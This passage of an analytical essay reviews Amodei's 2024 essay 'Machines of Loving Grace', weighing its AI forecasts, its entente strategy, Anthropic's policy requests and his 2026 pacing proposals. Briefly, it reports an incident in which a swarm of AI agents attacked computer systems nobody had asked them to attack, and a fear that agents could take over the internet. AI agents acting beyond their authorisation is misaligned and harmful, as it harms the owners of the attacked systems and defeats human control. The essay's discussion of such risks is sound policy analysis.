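Events have since moved closer to Anthropic's forecast, but two 2026 updates still point to a later date. In a follow-up for Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, found in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI coding had improved faster than it expected. It calculated that an AI able to take over a company's coding would arrive in 2028 if events continued at about 65% of the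 pace in *AI 2027*.

### The forecast in December 2026

In early December 2026 the announcement's window is still open, but AI meets the essay's definition only in part.

To illustrate the pure intelligence of powerful AI, Amodei first gave the example of proving unsolved theorems. In January 2026 he wrote that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. Greenblatt's follow-up suggests that models largely meet another of Amodei's examples, writing difficult software from scratch, at least where the result is easy to check.

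But the definition requires this standard in most relevant fields. In the same follow-up for Redwood Research, Greenblatt was most optimistic about software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. Scientific discovery needs new ideas, and in biology a single check can take months of experiments. Success at such software tasks is therefore weak evidence that AI is smarter than a Nobel winner in biology.

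The essay requires AI to use a computer better than the best humans, which is a high standard. The submission sets a low one, which AI had partly met before Anthropic wrote the submission. Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024 that developers had already added computer use and image generation. The standard for controlling laboratory equipment is also low, because the essay doesn't specify how well AI must do it, and a model that writes code can send commands to any machine with a digital connection.

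At the start of 2026, AI's ability to work independently was behind Greenblatt's schedule. In January, Amodei cited METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, could do tasks that take a person about four hours with 50% reliability. Greenblatt guessed that the figure for real engineering work inside an AI company was about half of METR's, or two hours, while his schedule called for a full day's work by March. In his follow-up, he was far more optimistic. He expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at fairly difficult software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, if the results were easy to check. That would go well beyond the essay's "hours, days, or weeks", but only for one kind of work and with a lower success rate than a good employee's.

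The number of copies depends on the size of data centres as well as on the model. Amodei told Fridman in 2024 that companies would be able to run millions of copies within two to three years, whether or not the models were powerful by then. Models already had the speed he described, since he had based it on how fast the models of 2024 could read and write. Copies can also work together. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, as Amodei describes it, a swarm of agents cooperated in attacking computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. A country of geniuses also requires each copy to have the ability of a genius.

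Early 2027 still looks too early as an expected date for powerful AI, although AI improved faster in 2026 than Greenblatt had expected. No outcome could disprove the versions of the forecast that say "as early as" or "as soon as". The claim that powerful AI will exist before this administration ends is still unresolved, but more plausible now than in March 2025.

### When do the 5 to 10 years begin?

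In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", or between 2031 and 2036. He was counting from the time of writing, whereas in the 2024 essay he counted from the arrival of powerful AI. In June 2026 he had still described powerful AI as likely to arrive in a year or two. On that schedule, the original forecast would give a range of about 2032 to 2038.

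The difference is small enough to be casual rounding, and "could" still allows that it might not happen. But the new wording drops one of the two conditions that made the original forecast hard to test.

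## How has the vision shaped what Anthropic asks for and does?

Anthropic's later policy work is closest to the section of *Machines of Loving Grace* on peace and governance, where Amodei proposed the entente strategy. Five months later, Anthropic asked the White House for many of the measures the strategy would need. Amodei was still defending a version of the strategy in late 2026, while also calling on AI companies to slow down.

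### The entente strategy

The strategy works in steps:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply chain for AI.
2. It scales quickly, building larger models and data centres as fast as it can.
3. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them.
4. It uses AI to gain "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick.
5. It offers the benefits of powerful AI, the carrot, to more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
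6. Its worst adversaries become isolated, until they would do better to stop competing and accept the benefits too.

Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. In his critical reply, *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark quotes the plan at length and notes that the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, also calls it the "entente".

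Amodei thought even a temporary lead could be enough for the plan to succeed, but its incentive for other countries works only while they cannot build powerful AI themselves. A government that expected to catch up in two years might wait. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that a short lead might last because each generation of AI can help build the next, so the leader may keep pulling further ahead.

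### What Anthropic asked the White House for

In its OSTP submission, Anthropic made requests that roughly match most of these steps.

| Part of the strategy | Anthropic's requests |
|---|---|
| Secure the supply chain | Share intelligence about threats with AI companies; set security standards for the computers that train and run AI |
| Scale quickly | Build 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027; speed up permits |
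| Deny rivals chips | Control sales of the H20 chip; require agreements with some countries that host American chips; lower the threshold for licence-free orders; fund enforcement |
| Gain military superiority | Speed up AI research and purchasing by the Defense Department and intelligence agencies |
| Share the benefits with supporters | None |

Anthropic's chip requests were its most detailed. American export controls did not cover the H20, a chip made for sale to China. It was weaker than the leading H100 chip for the first stage of training, but very good at generating text. Developers increasingly improve models by having them attempt problems and rewarding good answers, which requires generating a lot of text. The H20 was therefore more useful to Chinese companies than its performance in the first stage of training suggested.

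Anthropic also wanted countries with a high risk of chip smuggling to sign an agreement with the United States before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. The agreement would require these countries to align their export controls with America's, act against smuggling to China and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. A separate rule let buyers in many countries order fewer than 1,700 H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. These orders did not count towards any cap, so Anthropic asked for a lower threshold.

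Anthropic based its request for electrical power on a projection that training one frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027. It warned that developers who couldn't get enough might move abroad, where their models would be easier to steal. It also wanted the government to identify every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to those tasks. That would make the government more productive, but also create a large market for companies like Anthropic.

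These similarities do not show that the essay led to the requests. Anthropic cited it only to point readers to a fuller discussion of powerful AI, and never used the word "entente". The government had begun restricting chip sales in President Trump's first term, years before Amodei wrote the essay. The essay is more clearly linked to the request for better economic data. Anthropic used the essay's phrase "country of geniuses" to argue that AI would transform the economy, and then asked the Census Bureau to add questions about AI to its surveys.

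Anthropic's advice on the American action plan left out the carrot of sharing AI's benefits with other countries. Anthropic wrote about spreading the gains across American society, but not about bringing medicine or economic growth to poor countries. Although it is natural for such advice to concentrate on America, Amodei had written that poor countries would not share in the gains by default, so the benefits to those countries were the ones that most needed a government's help.

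### Does the strategy feed an arms race?

Tegmark argues that "scaling quickly" means racing to build human-level AI. If democracies race, he says, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because he expects developers to build human-level AI before anyone knows how to control it. Everyone would then lose no matter who finished first, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

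Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. The United States and China would each adopt safety standards out of self-interest, as they already do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could not release human-level AI until they could show quantitatively that it was safe. Tegmark thinks that tool AI could deliver almost everything that excites people about AI, including medical advances, and that the rest is worth waiting decades for. Amodei's compressed 21st century, however, requires millions of AI systems doing research autonomously. Tool AI would probably bring cures more slowly, so the choice between the two plans depends largely on how likely a loss of control is.

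A writer in the magazine Current Affairs made a related objection to *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that Amodei overlooks the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive preparations look aggressive to another and provoke an arms race. He also thought Amodei should have asked whether China is aggressive abroad, since that is what matters to other countries and an autocracy need not be aggressive.

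Amodei's main answer, which he gave in January 2026, is that authoritarian countries would keep developing AI even if democracies held back, because it is so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement to stop. He also feared that a country with a large lead could dominate all the others, so he worries about what an autocracy might do abroad as well as at home.

He proposed slowing China instead. China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, he wrote, so refusing to sell it chips would give democracies a "buffer" in which they could build AI more carefully and still stay ahead.

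This gave chip controls a new purpose. In the 2024 plan, they and fast scaling helped democracies build a lead. In the 2026 version, they also let democracies scale more slowly. This partly answers Tegmark, because a country with a comfortable lead has less reason to cut corners. It does not resolve the security dilemma, since China could see the controls as hostile and work harder on its own chips. Companies in the leading countries might also compete with one another instead of using the lead to slow down.

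Amodei also wanted democracies to have AI for defence, but not to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own people. He wrote that Anthropic considers it important to supply AI to American and allied defence and intelligence agencies because democracies need help resisting autocracies, which is also the reasoning behind the entente strategy in "Machines of Loving Grace".

### From warnings to a slowdown

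*The Adolescence of Technology* was about how civilisation could survive long enough to reach the safe future described in the 2024 essay. Amodei imagined a country of 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027 and asked what a national security adviser should fear. His list included AI with hostile goals, terrorists, dictators and mass unemployment.

He also set himself rules like those of 2024, when he had warned against treating AI as a promise of salvation. One was to avoid "doomerism", which he defined as both believing that doom is inevitable and thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. The others were to admit uncertainty and to keep government intervention as narrow as possible. He therefore wanted to start with laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and he called the idea of "stopping or even substantially slowing" AI untenable.

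By June, Amodei wanted binding rules. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how seriously AI could threaten cybersecurity. He proposed that independent testers examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that failed, much as it can ground an unsafe aircraft.

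The June essay also turned more of the 2024 vision into policy proposals. Amodei noted that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process, and asked regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI predictions in place of some experiments. He restated the entente as a global coalition whose members would share chips and deny them to adversaries. This time he included an incentive to join. Members would share AI's economic benefits, and common rules for approving drugs could help bring them to developing countries. But he gave this only a few sentences and no target, whereas Anthropic's 2025 request for electric power specified an amount and a date. The technology news site The Decoder called the coalition "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

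That summer Amodei signed an open letter from AI company employees about the need to be able to pace AI development. Anthropic endorsed it, as Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In September, Amodei went further, saying that companies must actually slow down.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* opens with AI's benefits. Amodei links to the 2024 essay, recalls his father's death, and mentions surviving an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He then explains what changed his mind. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he thought this could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

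His plan had three parts:

- **Embedded evaluators:** each leading company would give outside experts the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety work and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- **Democratic coordination:** companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
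- **Global coordination:** democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general. Under the proposal, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, puts the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January.

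### Does pacing fit the 2024 vision?

Pacing retains the claim behind Amodei's leverage argument, that the size of the risks depends on what people do. In Part 2, he used that claim to argue that how companies build AI matters as much as whether they build it.

The drawback of a delay is that the benefits arrive later. Suppose powerful AI would bring a century of benefits if it arrived safely. A one-year delay gives up about 1% of them, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe arrival by about one percentage point. By this calculation, a short delay could easily serve the vision, but the calculation doesn't show that people would die during the extra year.

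Amodei argues that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show many of the problems that researchers need to solve, so extra time is more useful now. This is a good reason for waiting until 2026 to slow down, but it doesn't show that a year or two is enough.

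Pacing is harder to reconcile with "scaling quickly". Amodei still relies on the buffer. He would slow down at home but keep chips from China so that democracies stay ahead. In Part 2, he says the United States should maintain export controls while it seeks cooperation with China on safety. In January, by contrast, he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI and hoped for only "a slight moderation" in speed. The change moves him closer to Tegmark, though he still rejects a halt.

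The vision also limits how cautious Amodei will be. In Part 2, one of his reasons for opposing a pause is that "there are great benefits to AI". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei always feels obliged to open with AI's potential, and that he asserts without argument that things will turn out well if everyone does their job. A reader who doubted the benefits, or thought they could wait, would have less reason to prefer pacing to a pause.

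Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, makes the opposing case. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the lead alone cannot give democracies enough time. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

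### How much time does it buy?

The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's own six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, according to Lifland's post. The effect is probably this small because Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research and its competitors can carry on as before.

The waiting periods do more. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how long such periods would delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. These delays are longer than a single wait, presumably because companies must wait again after each new model. They are still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly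 worse. Even the 60-day rule would provide only about a third of the one-year minimum of Amodei's range.

These numbers are rough because they come from a model of unprecedented events. They also leave out the effect of Anthropic's example on its competitors, which is central to Amodei's "race to the top". If other companies or Congress adopted stronger limits because Anthropic went first, the effect would be much larger than 2 to 3 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is not persuaded. He had compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. After reading Part 2, he revised the slower speed to 85 km/h.

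### Who should set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that AI companies should not make this decision at all. He believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale.

Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it. He adds that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn, many will eventually apply to work at the company they are checking. If Anthropic's backers pay them equally well, they will hardly be independent.

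Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had already asked in June for the government to have the power to block unsafe models, and in September he called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies. Karpf wrote before Part 2, but the laws it proposes do not remove his underlying worry, because a company can support binding rules and still try to shape them around what it already does.

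### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and warned in it that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and repeats familiar phrases about maximising AI's upside and minimising its downside. Amodei's 2024 essay also refers to AI's "upside", but the language is too common to show that the prospectus drew on the essay.

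On pacing, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it would accept embedded evaluators but that the rest of the plan had to apply to the whole industry, according to Mowshowitz. He also reports that Anthropic's core business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Five weeks later, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training and observe the 14-day wait on its own. This went slightly further than the prospectus had suggested and slowed the self-improvement on which the business plan depends, though too little to threaten the plan. Investors did not seem worried; Parekh notes that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

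### Giving money away

The founders' philanthropy may be linked to the essay's hopes for poor countries. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He added that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company had promised to match their donations. He praised the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV, for helping to save tens of millions of lives in the developing world. But he presented the pledges as a response to the inequality that AI might cause, and he didn't mention the 2024 essay or say how much of the money would go to poor countries.
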